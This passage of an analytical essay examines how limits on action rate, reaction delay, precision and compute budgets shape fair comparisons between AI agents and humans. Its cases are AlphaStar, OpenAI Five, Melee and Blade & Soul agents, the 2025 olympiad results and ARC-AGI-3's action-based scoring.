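AlphaStar's five-second peak in game 2, 495 APM, came during the attack that probably won it the game. The agent moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them bunched together, concentrated its fire on his most vulnerable units and lifted others off the ground to disable them. It then attacked his workers. Meanwhile, it gave a few orders at its own base to keep production going. MaNa looks faster by both average and peak, but AlphaStar was giving precise orders at a rate that MaNa reached only by tapping keys.

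To find out how fast professionals are in fights, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally quick, and collected 51 recordings of tournament games with at least one of them. He set some aside because the current version of the game couldn't open them or because they repeated players, maps or match-ups, and he stopped at 15, which seemed enough. For each player in a game, he used a program called Scelight to find the three five-second periods with the highest action rates. He then watched the recording to see whether the player was mainly fighting in those periods, and added two to four periods of combat per player, also five seconds long. He examined the five games between MaNa and AlphaStar too, again with about ten periods from each.

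| Five-second rates | Professionals in tournaments | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Typical peaks outside combat | Often 550–600 APM | Not reported |
| Peaks in combat | Mostly 200–350 APM, with some much higher | 14 cases above 400 APM |
| Lowest combat peak with which a player won | 215 APM | Just under 500 APM |

On six occasions AlphaStar averaged more than 500 APM for longer than five seconds. A few professionals also appeared to exceed 450 in combat, but Korzekwa found that they were mixing orders to fighting units with repeated clicks and orders to produce new units. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage over MaNa was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

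Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in this work. He isn't an expert player, and he had to judge by eye whether someone was mainly fighting. The recommendations he used came from a small group, who may have overlooked faster players. Scelight seemed to place events a few seconds off, a serious problem when each period lasts only five seconds. The five-second length was a convention among players. Scelight also leaves out some actions, such as camera movements.

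His way of choosing periods may also exaggerate the gap. A search for the highest rates would find AlphaStar's fastest fighting, because its highest rates came in fights. The humans' highest rates mostly came outside fights, so the sample includes their fastest fighting only if it was among the two to four periods he chose by hand. Korzekwa acknowledges this once, saying that he may have missed a faster fight in the match whose winner peaked at 215. A fairer procedure would first mark every fight in every recording and then take each player's highest rate within them.

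Even so, these errors would have to be large to close the gap. AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win was more than twice the lowest peak for a human winner, and Korzekwa had looked for the fastest humans. His data are good evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than professionals normally do, but weaker evidence for the exact human maximum. He says he had difficulty finding a good value for a limit on combat.

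### Did speed win the games?

Showing that AlphaStar was faster is easier than showing that it won because it was faster. Korzekwa thinks speed was probably the reason, but also thinks many of DeepMind's critics underestimated how hard the question is. When MaNa took questions after the broadcast, he said AlphaStar had won because of its mechanics, meaning its control of units. He said it had come out ahead whenever the two armies were similar in size, and that few decisions had been crucial.

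The best argument on DeepMind's side comes from older programs. Many StarCraft bots issue thousands of commands a minute, yet none had come close to beating a professional. Irpan observes that speed helps little without some idea of how to use it. He admired AlphaStar's judgement of when to attack and when to retreat, which requires a guess about the enemy's whole army. The older bots' failures show that speed alone wasn't enough to beat MaNa, but AlphaStar may still have needed both its speed and its judgement.

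Game 4 shows why AlphaStar's decisions are hard to separate from its clicking. AlphaStar built a large army of Stalkers, mobile units that can teleport over short distances. MaNa had Immortals, which normally defeat them. The agent divided its Stalkers into three groups, attacked from several sides at once and withdrew before the Immortals could do much damage. A participant in the discussion of the AI Impacts article said that a big Stalker army shouldn't beat a big Immortal army, and that the game's balance breaks down when control is this good. DeepMind credited the wins to decisions rather than click rate, but building so many Stalkers would usually have been a mistake for a human, and it was a good decision for AlphaStar only because its clicking let it control them so well.

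A rematch under tighter limits would be a direct test, but it matters how the limits are set. Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) forecasts how AlphaStar would do with bursts limited to 700 APM, which he took to be roughly MaNa's level. He suspected that its existing strategies would falter, but still thought it more likely than not that the agent would be very strong within a year. How strict this limit is depends on how actions are counted, which is easy to confuse. If the count is of the agent's own actions over five seconds, 700 is looser than the limit of 600 that AlphaStar already had. A limit of 700 would have been a real restriction under the game's own count, but it would still have been based on a human peak that includes a lot of key tapping.

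Scientific American reports that DeepMind cut the limit from 50 actions per five seconds to 22 before AlphaStar played on the public European servers. DeepMind later trained agents under different limits to see how much speed contributed to their strength.

Irpan thinks the anger in January had less to do with AlphaStar's speed than with what DeepMind had led people to expect. Everything DeepMind had said about the averages was true. But viewers who heard that AlphaStar acted within human limits took this to mean it would do nothing a human couldn't do. When it made superhuman moves, they felt DeepMind had broken an implicit promise. Irpan suspects nobody would have minded an agent that openly used thousands of APM throughout.

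### Did the agent save up its actions?

Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar "seems to reserve a substantial portion of its limited actions budget" until a critical moment. If so, the agent had learned to act less at quiet times so that it could act more in fights. But the recording would look the same if the agent just gave the orders each moment required, since fights require more orders than quiet times do.

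Under the four limits, an unused action was lost after a minute at most, so the agent couldn't build up a reserve over the whole match. If it played at 180 APM, its average in game 2, and then fought at 495 APM for five seconds, the burst would take about 41 actions. Including the play at 180 APM around it, the total would be 71 actions in fifteen seconds, 116 in thirty and 206 in a minute. The limits for those periods were 100, 160 and 300, so the agent didn't need to save actions for that burst.

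Saving would have helped only in a longer fight. At 495 APM the agent takes 8.25 actions a second, and at 180 APM it takes 3. If it fights for x seconds after playing at its usual rate, the fifteen-second limit requires that

8.25x + 3(15 − x) ≤ 100, and therefore x ≤ 10.5.

If the agent did nothing before the fight, it could play fast for at most 12.1 seconds (8.25x ≤ 100). Idling would gain it about a second and a half of fast play, but its base would suffer in the meantime.

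If the agent instead averaged 277 APM in quiet play, the figure DeepMind gives as its average, the thirty-second limit would stop the burst after about 5.9 seconds. Complete idleness beforehand would roughly double that time, so the agent would have had a good reason to save actions. But if the 277 comes from the game's counter, which counts orders with a target twice, the agent acted at a lower rate and had less reason to save. DeepMind's post doesn't state which count it used.

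AlphaStar could learn to save up actions, because with each action it also chose how long to wait before the next one. It first learned these pauses from recordings of human play, and reinforcement learning then lengthened or shortened them according to what won games. Some of its pauses may therefore be copies of human ones. Others may reflect how little it had to do, since it saw the whole map and didn't need to click on things to inspect them.

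To tell whether an agent saves actions for fights or simply acts faster because fights demand it, a researcher would have to look at the seconds before fights. An agent that saves should slow down before launching an attack, compared with equally quiet moments when no attack follows. It should slow down more under a tight limit than under a loose one, and hardly at all without a limit. A comparison with the same agent before reinforcement learning would show whether it had merely copied the pauses from human players. Korzekwa's peaks can't be used to test this, because they show how fast the agent was in fights but not whether it had held back beforehand. The published recordings would allow the comparison with quiet moments, but DeepMind used a different agent in every game, so there are few fights from which to judge each agent.

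## Checking reaction delay and precision

A cap on actions per minute doesn't restrict how soon an agent responds to an event or how accurately it aims. Developers often report response time as an average too. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on an observation, and denied that it had won its matches through faster reactions. MaNa said after losing to AlphaStar that he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

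An agent can average 350 milliseconds by reacting in 100 milliseconds to the fifth of events that matter most and in 412.5 milliseconds to the rest. In general, if a share p of events matter and the agent responds to those in f milliseconds, it keeps to a mean of m by responding to the others in

(m − pf) / (1 − p)

milliseconds. If only one event in twenty matters, the others need take only 363 milliseconds, 13 more than the mean.

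DeepMind also published a histogram of AlphaStar's delays, which is more informative than the mean. But it pools all the agent's actions, so it can't show whether the fast ones came in fights. The delays are also measured from the agent's observation of an event rather than from the event itself. AlphaStar chose how long to wait after each action, and if it observed nothing during that wait, its full reaction delay was sometimes longer than the histogram suggests.

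### How fast people react

Whether 350 milliseconds is a human speed depends on the task. In a simple reaction task, a person knows what will appear and has a single response ready. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and the mouse. Before that correction, the average was 218 milliseconds for the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, and 239 for the oldest, aged 59 to 65. The standard deviation of one person's times was typically 40 milliseconds.

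The researchers counted a press less than 110 milliseconds after the bull's eye as a false alarm, so they would have discarded the 100-millisecond reactions in the example above if a person had made them.

In a choice reaction task, a person must also identify the event and pick the response that goes with it. Participants in *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions* saw an arrow pointing left or right and pressed the matching key. Young people averaged 365 milliseconds and older people 414. These means may be slightly low, because participants had to respond within 500 milliseconds. A choice between two keys seems to take young people about 150 milliseconds longer than a simple reaction. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different equipment, and Woods and colleagues note that hardware can add as much as 100 milliseconds to a measured reaction time.

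A player in a real match has to recognise one of many possible events, choose among many responses and often move a mouse. So a designer who copies a 250-millisecond reaction time from a simple reaction experiment probably gives the agent an advantage. AlphaStar's mean delay of 350 milliseconds is close to the human mean for a two-way choice and looks reasonable as a mean.

### Fixed, random and chosen delays

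If a delay is fixed, every response takes the same time, so the mean is also the minimum. If the delay is random and unrelated to events in the game, the agent will sometimes respond very fast by luck, but it can't save its fast responses for important events. Over many matches, its mean delay will be the same in fights as elsewhere. If the agent chooses its own delay, its mean in fights can be far below its overall mean, as in the 350-millisecond example.

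A random delay can still allow many superhuman reactions, so a designer who wants to rule them out needs a minimum delay, whatever the mean. Canaan and colleagues mention "sticky actions", a method for Atari games in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Its inventors wanted to stop agents from memorising sequences of moves, but Canaan and colleagues say it also avoids inhuman reaction speeds. If the game repeats the old action with probability p in each frame, an agent that keeps choosing the new action waits p/(1 − p) frames on average. With p at 0.25 and 60 frames a second, this adds under 6 milliseconds, and three actions in four take effect at once. To add 230 milliseconds on average, p would have to be 0.93, and about 7% of actions would still take effect immediately.

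### Acting on time despite a delay

An agent with a fixed delay can still act at the right moment if it can foresee the event. People depend on foresight too. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, point to optical illusions which suggest that the brain places moving objects where it expects them to be now. This helps explain how a tennis player returns a serve.

They gave a similar ability to an agent for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a console fighting game. They put the agent's actions in a queue, so that an action chosen at step t takes effect at step t + d. To choose well, the agent needs to know the state of the game at that later step. It knows the current state sₜ and the queued actions q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, in the order in which the game will carry them out. A trained model P estimates the next state from a state and an action, and the agent applies it d times:

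ŝ₀ = sₜ, and then ŝᵢ₊₁ = P(ŝᵢ, qᵢ).

The last estimate is a forecast of the game's state when the new action takes effect, and the agent picks its action for that state.

Without such forecasts, agents performed much worse when delayed. The researchers trained agents on six Atari games with delays from 0 to 333 milliseconds, and longer delays lowered scores in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were slightly mixed. Delay also sharply reduced performance in Melee against the game's built-in opponent. The researchers then trained three Melee agents against one another, each with a delay of 200 milliseconds, or four steps. The agent that forecast all four steps won by a wide margin against the agents that forecast two steps or none.

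The researchers tested their agents against "Professor Pro", the top Melee player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. An agent with a 200-millisecond delay and no forecasts lost all six games after a week's training. An agent with the same delay that used forecasts won three games out of eight after only three days' training. They then trained this second agent for another week with a delay of 233 milliseconds, and it won two games out of seven.

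These are very few games, but they suggest that forecasting made up for a good part of the delay. The delay was a real handicap, since earlier Melee agents without one had beaten professionals. An important weakness was that the model treated the opponent as part of the environment and didn't try to work out his likely decisions, which are much harder to predict than the path of a character in mid-air. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the computer could no longer calculate the forecasts fast enough to play live.

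A delay therefore handicaps an agent only to the extent that the next fraction of a second is unpredictable. A racing driver alone on a track meets few surprises, because the road doesn't move. When Wurman and colleagues (2022) retrained Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo with artificial delays, it still lapped faster than human drivers. This is good evidence that the agent's speed on an empty track didn't come from quick reactions, but weaker evidence about racing against other cars.

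Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind ran a similar test on agents trained to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. The agents reacted faster and shot more accurately than people, but they still outperformed the human players after the researchers worsened their reaction times and aim. Such an experiment is more convincing than a published mean because it shows how changing the suspect ability affects the results.

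### The Blade & Soul agent

Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent for another fighting game, the duels in Blade & Soul, an online role-playing game from the South Korean company NCSOFT. The agent would face professional players, so they delayed its decisions by 230 milliseconds on average, which they give as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. They also had both sides play the same class of character with the same skills.

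The paper doesn't report how widely the delay varied. The agent made a decision every 100 milliseconds, so the time between an opponent's move and the agent's response must have varied by up to about 100 milliseconds even if the added delay was constant.

The researchers trained three versions of the agent. The aggressive one lost a little reward for every moment that passed and for keeping its distance. The defensive one had neither penalty and put more weight on preserving its own health. The balanced one was in between. Two professionals played all three in private tests, and three others played one version each at the 2018 world championship. The aggressive agent won 11 games and lost 1, the balanced agent won 5 and lost 7, and the defensive agent won 5 and lost 5.

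The win rates are only rough because the professionals in the private tests played as many games as they liked against each version. Still, the average delay can't explain such a large difference in win rates, since it was the same for all three agents. In an interview, the professionals partly explained the difference by saying that people often need a break between bouts of fighting, while the aggressive agent attacked continuously. No limit on reaction time would have removed this advantage in stamina.

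### OpenAI Five and its instant interrupts

OpenAI changed the reaction delay of OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent's reaction time averaged 80 milliseconds. This was much faster than a human's, but the agent averaged only 150 to 170 actions per minute, so a cap of 180 would not have affected its average. OpenAI called frame-perfect timing "trivial" for the agent.

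The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman calculating the agent's average reaction time. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent looked at every fourth frame. It therefore saw an event 0, 1, 2 or 3 frames after it happened, or 1.5 frames on average, and could respond one frame later. Its average reaction time was 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or 82.5 milliseconds. By the same calculation, its fastest reactions took one frame, or 33 milliseconds.

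The next month, before a public match against former professionals and commentators, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It saw no evidence that the agent played differently and said that Five's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. That may be true, but OpenAI did not give the agent's win rates at the two delays.

Five won two of the three games, and the longer delay didn't end the complaints. According to Canaan and colleagues, the AI researcher Mike Cook pointed out that Five interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans, even though humans can in theory react in 200 milliseconds. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player MoonMeander recalls that he was about to kill an enemy hero when a courier, a unit that carries items, brought it a healing salve at the "frame-perfect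 moment", and the hero used it instantly. MoonMeander was sure no human could have done that.

Several things can explain how an agent with a human-sized delay does what people can't. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, an agent that responds every time can interrupt any spell that takes noticeably longer than that to cast. A person has to notice the spell, recognise it, choose a response and point at the caster, and may be looking at another part of the fight. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their agent received all the available information at every step, while a human has to click around to see it.

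Using the salve may not have been a reaction. A player or agent that sees a courier approaching can prepare to use what it brings. OpenAI had written a fixed program to control the courier, instead of leaving it to Five's neural network, so the salve's timing may have owed more to that program and to luck than to reflexes.

A simpler explanation for the combined abilities is that five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes and received almost identical observations. Giving every copy the same delay makes the heroes act later, but they can still act together. People can't act together so exactly. If five people respond to one signal and their times vary independently by 40 milliseconds, as in the simple reaction experiment, the slowest will respond on average about 93 milliseconds after the fastest, even if all five have the same mean.

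In their report on the completed project, Berner and colleagues describe the delay more exactly. The agent received four frames at a time as one observation, and the game ran for four more frames while the network computed its response. The agent therefore responded to a surprising event 5 to 8 frames later (167 to 267 milliseconds), depending on where the event fell among the four observed frames. If all four positions are equally likely, the mean is 217 milliseconds. OpenAI chose this design partly to bring reaction times closer to those of humans and partly to save computing time, since the game and the network no longer had to wait for each other. The researchers compare the range with a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds, but add that this figure probably underestimates how long people take to react during a game of Dota.

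The agent could also choose which of the next four frames each action would take effect on. It never learned to use this option, and acting on the earliest frame worked better. The choice covered only 100 milliseconds, and OpenAI set no average delay that the agent could have exploited by waiting.

In April 2019, Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Irpan (2019) thought its reactions looked more believable this time, like those of a player with very good mechanics. He wasn't sure whether OpenAI had lengthened the delay, and guessed that there was a fixed delay between deciding and acting. But the published range of 167 to 267 milliseconds includes the 200 milliseconds that OpenAI had announced before the match the previous August. Unless the earlier figure was wrong, Five's delays were similar in both matches but left its opponents in August and Irpan in April with quite different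 impressions, so an observer's impression is a poor way to estimate a delay.

### Precision and Fitts's law

DeepMind conceded in its post that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise" than a professional's. Precision affects what a cap on the action rate is worth, because people can click faster only by clicking less accurately. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts described how long a person takes to move a hand to a target:

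T = a + b log₂(2D / W).

Here T is the movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target and W is the target's width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits, so doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit of difficulty and b milliseconds to the movement time.

For illustration, take a quick player with a = 50 milliseconds and b = 100 milliseconds per bit.

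| Distance to the unit | Width of the unit | Difficulty | Time per click | Clicks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 pixels | 40 pixels | 2 bits | 250 ms | 240 |
| 640 pixels | 40 pixels | 5 bits | 550 ms | 109 |
| 640 pixels | 20 pixels | 6 bits | 650 ms | 92 |

An agent that selects a unit by name or exact coordinates takes the same time however small or far away the unit is. Under a cap of 240 actions per minute (APM), it can issue 240 accurate orders a minute to small units at opposite ends of the screen. A human player can reach that rate only if the targets are large and close together.

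If he speeds up to 350 milliseconds per click on units 640 pixels apart, he makes 171 clicks a minute. By the formula, that time allows 3 bits, which at that distance corresponds to a target 160 pixels wide. Researchers usually take this to mean that about 96% of his clicks land within a band of that width. If the clicks scatter around the centre in a bell curve, only about 40% will land on a unit 40 pixels wide. The player and the agent would both show 171 APM, but he would give only about 68 of his intended orders a minute, compared with the agent's 171.

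Real players reduce this aiming time by drawing a box round a group of units, selecting an army with one key, or clicking on open ground, where a few pixels make no difference. Fitts's law also leaves out the time needed to decide where to click. The example therefore exaggerates the difference over a whole match, but it is close to the kind of fight that AlphaStar won with its Stalkers, where success depends on picking out single units among many.

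An agent may have an advantage in seeing as well as in clicking. Canaan and colleagues observe that an agent can judge whether an enemy is within range of a spell much more accurately than a person can, even if both see the same pixels. A human player has to leave a margin for error and will sometimes step too close or attack from too far away.

A designer can limit precision directly by making the agent wait for the time that Fitts's law predicts before each click, or by scattering its clicks as much as a person's. Either method requires measurements from skilled players on the game's own screen, because the constants a and b differ between people and devices. An agent will also adapt to either limit. If distant clicks take longer, it will prefer targets close together, as a human player does. If its clicks scatter, it will avoid orders that a near miss would ruin.

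### Would a long delay be enough?

The participant in the AI Impacts discussion who suggested delaying the agent by 400 to 500 milliseconds wanted this limit to replace all the others, so that nobody would have to measure and match human action rates, camera movements and accuracy. He argued that the delay would make the agent rely on imperfect predictions and learn to plan further ahead.

A fixed delay is better than a limit on the mean delay because it applies equally in a fight and in a quiet moment. It also makes bursts harder, even without a cap on the agent's rate, because the faster an agent issues commands, the more of them it must choose before seeing the effect of the first. An agent that issues r commands a second with a delay of d seconds has about r × d commands on their way at any time. With a delay of 450 milliseconds, that is nearly four commands at AlphaStar's peak of 495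 APM, and between one and two at 180 APM.

But having four commands on their way is only a moderate handicap if the agent can predict what its own units will do. It knows where it sent them and how fast they move. It can also plan an attack from several sides in advance and carry it out with perfect accuracy, since an attack it starts doesn't depend on its reaction time. The delay would hurt when the enemy responds, because that is harder to predict. How much it would hurt depends on how quickly fights change, and no published test of AlphaStar with such a delay settles the question.

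The Melee experiments give some reason to doubt that a reaction delay is enough. The delayed agents recovered part of their strength by forecasting, and the delay did not reduce the number of commands they issued. As Firoiu and colleagues point out, an agent that acts every other frame at 60 frames a second issues 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. Better forecasts would further weaken the effect of the delay, so an organiser couldn't assume that a delay that worked for one agent would work for the next.

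A delay of 450 milliseconds is too long for a fair contest, because the average young person needs less time than that to make a simple choice. The agent would react to surprises more slowly than its opponent but could still carry out a plan faster and more accurately. An organiser would do better to set a fixed delay near the choice reaction time of good players in that game, and to limit bursts and precision separately.

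## Checking a total budget of time, moves or computation

A chess clock gives each player a total time, such as 90 minutes for the first 40 moves, to divide as they like. A strong player may play a memorised opening in a few minutes, then think about one move for half an hour. Chess programs also spend more time on difficult positions, and nobody objects, so spending a budget unevenly isn't unfair in itself. AlphaStar's bursts of rapid clicks drew complaints because its opponents couldn't have matched them, even by saving clicks at quiet times.

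Judging a total budget means asking whether the machine can turn it into something no human could. It often can when the budget is clock time. In one minute, a person gets one minute of thought from one brain, while a program on n processors gets up to n processor-minutes. Half an hour on 1,000 processors gives up to 500 processor-hours. Because the program's owner can add processors without using more clock time, a time limit restricts computation only if the rules also fix the hardware.

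### Equal hours at the 2025 olympiads

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three problems. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five perfect solutions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of their models had scored 35 within the students' time limit. DeepMind's 2024 systems scored 28 but needed two to three days of computation, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

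A limit of four and a half hours would have excluded those older systems, but more hardware can finish the same computation in less time. If a computation divides perfectly among machines, 11 to 16 times as many machines can do two to three days of work in four and a half hours. DeepMind had switched to a different kind of model by 2025 and didn't state in its post how much hardware the new one used.

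The simplest way to use more machines is to attempt the same problem many times at once and submit the best result. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. If the model makes k independent attempts and can recognise a correct one, it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, a model that tries five problems solves all of them about 3% of the time with one attempt at each and 98% of the time with eight. Both runs take the same number of hours, but the second uses eight times the computation.

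The real gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way and because the model has to pick out the correct attempt without an answer key. Picking at random gains nothing. OpenAI's Alexander Wei reported that on problem 6, which neither company's model solved, the model "knew" it didn't have a correct solution. A model that can judge its own work can benefit from many attempts, though not on a problem where p is close to zero.

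Luong and Lockhart disclosed that DeepMind's model used "parallel thinking", exploring several solutions at once and combining them before it answered. It also had access to a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the olympiad's questions. OpenAI announced that its model had used no tools and no internet. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that the model "thinks for hours" and that there was plenty of room to increase the computation. In their announcements, neither company gave the number of parallel attempts or the total computation.

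Good attempts are easier to select in programming contests, because a program can be run on test cases. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how several copies of DeepMind's model each proposed a solution, ran tests and then revised their work based on all the attempts. The model solved 10 of the 12 problems within the contest's five hours, eight of them in the first 45 minutes, which would have placed it second among 139 university teams. Each team has three students who share one computer.

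Parallel work helps with the ranking too. The tiebreaker between teams that solved the same number of problems is the sum of the times at which they solved each one, plus penalties for wrong submissions. If three problems each take an hour, a team that solves them in turn adds 60 + 120 + 180 = 360 minutes to its total, while a system that solves all three at once adds 180.

The organisers of both contests confirmed that DeepMind's answers were correct but didn't check the system that had produced them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, told reporters that his organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods or how much computation they had used, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports. DeepMind said that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified its solutions, but in *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the olympiad's graders called claims of official grading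 "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is different from going through official channels.

### Tao's objection and a reply

The mathematician Terence Tao objected to treating an AI system's capability as a single quantity. He wrote that it varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources the system receives and how its results are reported. He imagined a team leader who changes the format of the International Mathematical Olympiad for his six students. The leader might let them work together on each problem, submit only the best of their six solutions, or silently withdraw the team if no solution is good enough. He might also put them in a machine that accelerates time, giving them months or years to think while four and a half hours pass outside. Students who don't always reach bronze under normal conditions might then win gold reliably.

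The time machine illustrates well the effect of extra processors under an equal-hours rule. No limit on hours or computation would solve the separate problem of silent withdrawal. If ten companies each had a one-in-five chance of a gold-medal score and only the successful ones announced a result, the public would see at least one gold 89% of the time and would never see a failure. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI models with one another or with the students without a controlled test whose method the competitors hadn't chosen themselves. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the competition.

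Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Tao's post in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. He accepted these objections but thought they mattered mainly when comparing models of similar strength. He argued that almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all the advantages Tao listed. He also called parallel runs "entirely fair for our purposes", because AI systems can use them in the real world, just as people can fire many neurons at once.

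His first argument is strong. In the formula above, most students have a p near zero on these problems, so a model that reaches gold with many attempts has an ability that most people lack. The comparison with neurons is weaker, because a student can't add neurons for the second paper, whereas a company can choose how many processors to use. The extra computation doesn't invalidate the result as evidence of what the models can do, which was Mowshowitz's question, but it does affect the claim that they competed under the same rules as the students. Scientific American's article makes this point by comparing a model that selects its best attempt to several students who work separately, then meet to choose the best solution and submit only that one.

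Developers could make such results easier to interpret by publishing k, the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cites a test in which the evaluation project MathArena ran publicly available models on the same problems in a "best-of-4" setting. Readers of that result at least know that the model had four attempts.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the budget is counted in actions instead of hours. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, built 135 turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people who are also new to the game. Clicking fast gives no advantage because the games advance only when the player acts.

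Under the current rules, a completed level l scores

Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²),

where aₗ is the number of actions the agent took and hₗ is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores 0. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15² = 1.32, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. *OPINE-World* (2026), a study of an agent for these games, resolves the discrepancy by squaring before applying the cap. Its formula reproduces 1,296 level scores on public scorecards when it uses the cap in force for each card. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scorer, gives the same formula. An agent therefore earns the full bonus by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not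 raise its score.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if there are two, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Players who got stuck don't affect the baseline, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

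The scorer then combines the levels of each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, because later levels are harder. If the agent completes k of a game's n levels, the game score is

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ).

The second term is the weighted average of the level scores, and the first caps it at the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes four levels out of five therefore can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

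*ARC-AGI-3* also explains why the scorer doesn't use one total for the whole game. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than 5, so a small lapse on level 6 would outweigh everything that happened on level 1. A single budget would also let an agent waste actions on one level that it had saved on another.

### Can one level make up for another?

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. An agent uses a trick to complete level 1 in 2 actions, matches the baseline on levels 2 to 4, and needs 100 actions for level 5. Before any cap, its level scores are 100, 1, 1, 1 and 0.04.

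| Scoring rule | Game score |
|---|---|
| No caps | 728% |
| Cap on the game score only | 100% |
| Current caps, with 1.15 per level | 69% |
| Same, but with 1.00 per level | 68% |

Without a cap on each level, the trick on the easiest level completely hides the poor result on the hardest. The current cap reduces the trick's benefit to one percentage point.

Squaring rewards uneven play, which makes such a cap more necessary. If two levels have equal weight and, again, baselines of 20, an agent that takes 20 actions on each has an average score of 1. If it takes 10 on one and 30 on the other, its total is still 40, but its average score rises to 2.22 without a cap and falls to 0.80 with the cap of 1.15.

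When the benchmark was released in March 2026, it had a cap of 1.00 and used the second-best human as its baseline. On 14 April, ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15 and made the median human the baseline, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, explains that under the old cap, a player would lose points for one weak level even after beating the baseline by a wide margin on every other level. A weak level could result from bad luck, since on at least one level an unlucky early choice made the shortest solution impossible.

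The new cap therefore allows some offsetting on purpose. In the five-level game, an agent that earns the full 1.15 on four levels can still score 100% with a weak result on the fifth. How weak depends on which level it is:

| Weak level | Lowest level score that still gives 100% for the game | Most actions allowed, with a baseline of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any, if the agent completes the level | No limit from the formula |
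| 2 | 0.025 | 126 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 23 |

A score of 100% no longer shows that an AI beat every level with at least the median human's efficiency, although ARC Prize describes it that way. It did under the cap of 1.00, but now an agent can take 100 actions on level 2, five times the baseline, and still receive 100% for the game. This allowance seems a reasonable protection against bad luck, and it is small on the later levels, which carry most of the weight. Anyone claiming that an agent matched humans on every level still needs the level scores as evidence.

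*momom2's Shortform* argues that squaring penalizes results below the human level for no reason, while the cap hides results above it, so the score comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching good human play. ARC Prize squares the score because an agent that needed twice as many actions as the human would otherwise still get half the credit. The complaint about the cap is fair, but there is a simple remedy, which is to report total actions beside the score, as *VISTA* does. This separates efficient agents from one another without letting a strong result on one level make up for a weak result on another.

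In its own tests of leading models, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because such a level would earn less than 4%. But an agent can't reach later levels without completing the earlier ones. If it fails to finish level 2 of a five-level game within the limit, it scores at most 1/15, or 7%. Without the limit, an agent that finished level 2 with six times the baseline and matched the baseline on every other level would score 87%. The effect is therefore negligible only if agents that struggle on one level also struggle on later ones.

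### Thinking that the score doesn't count

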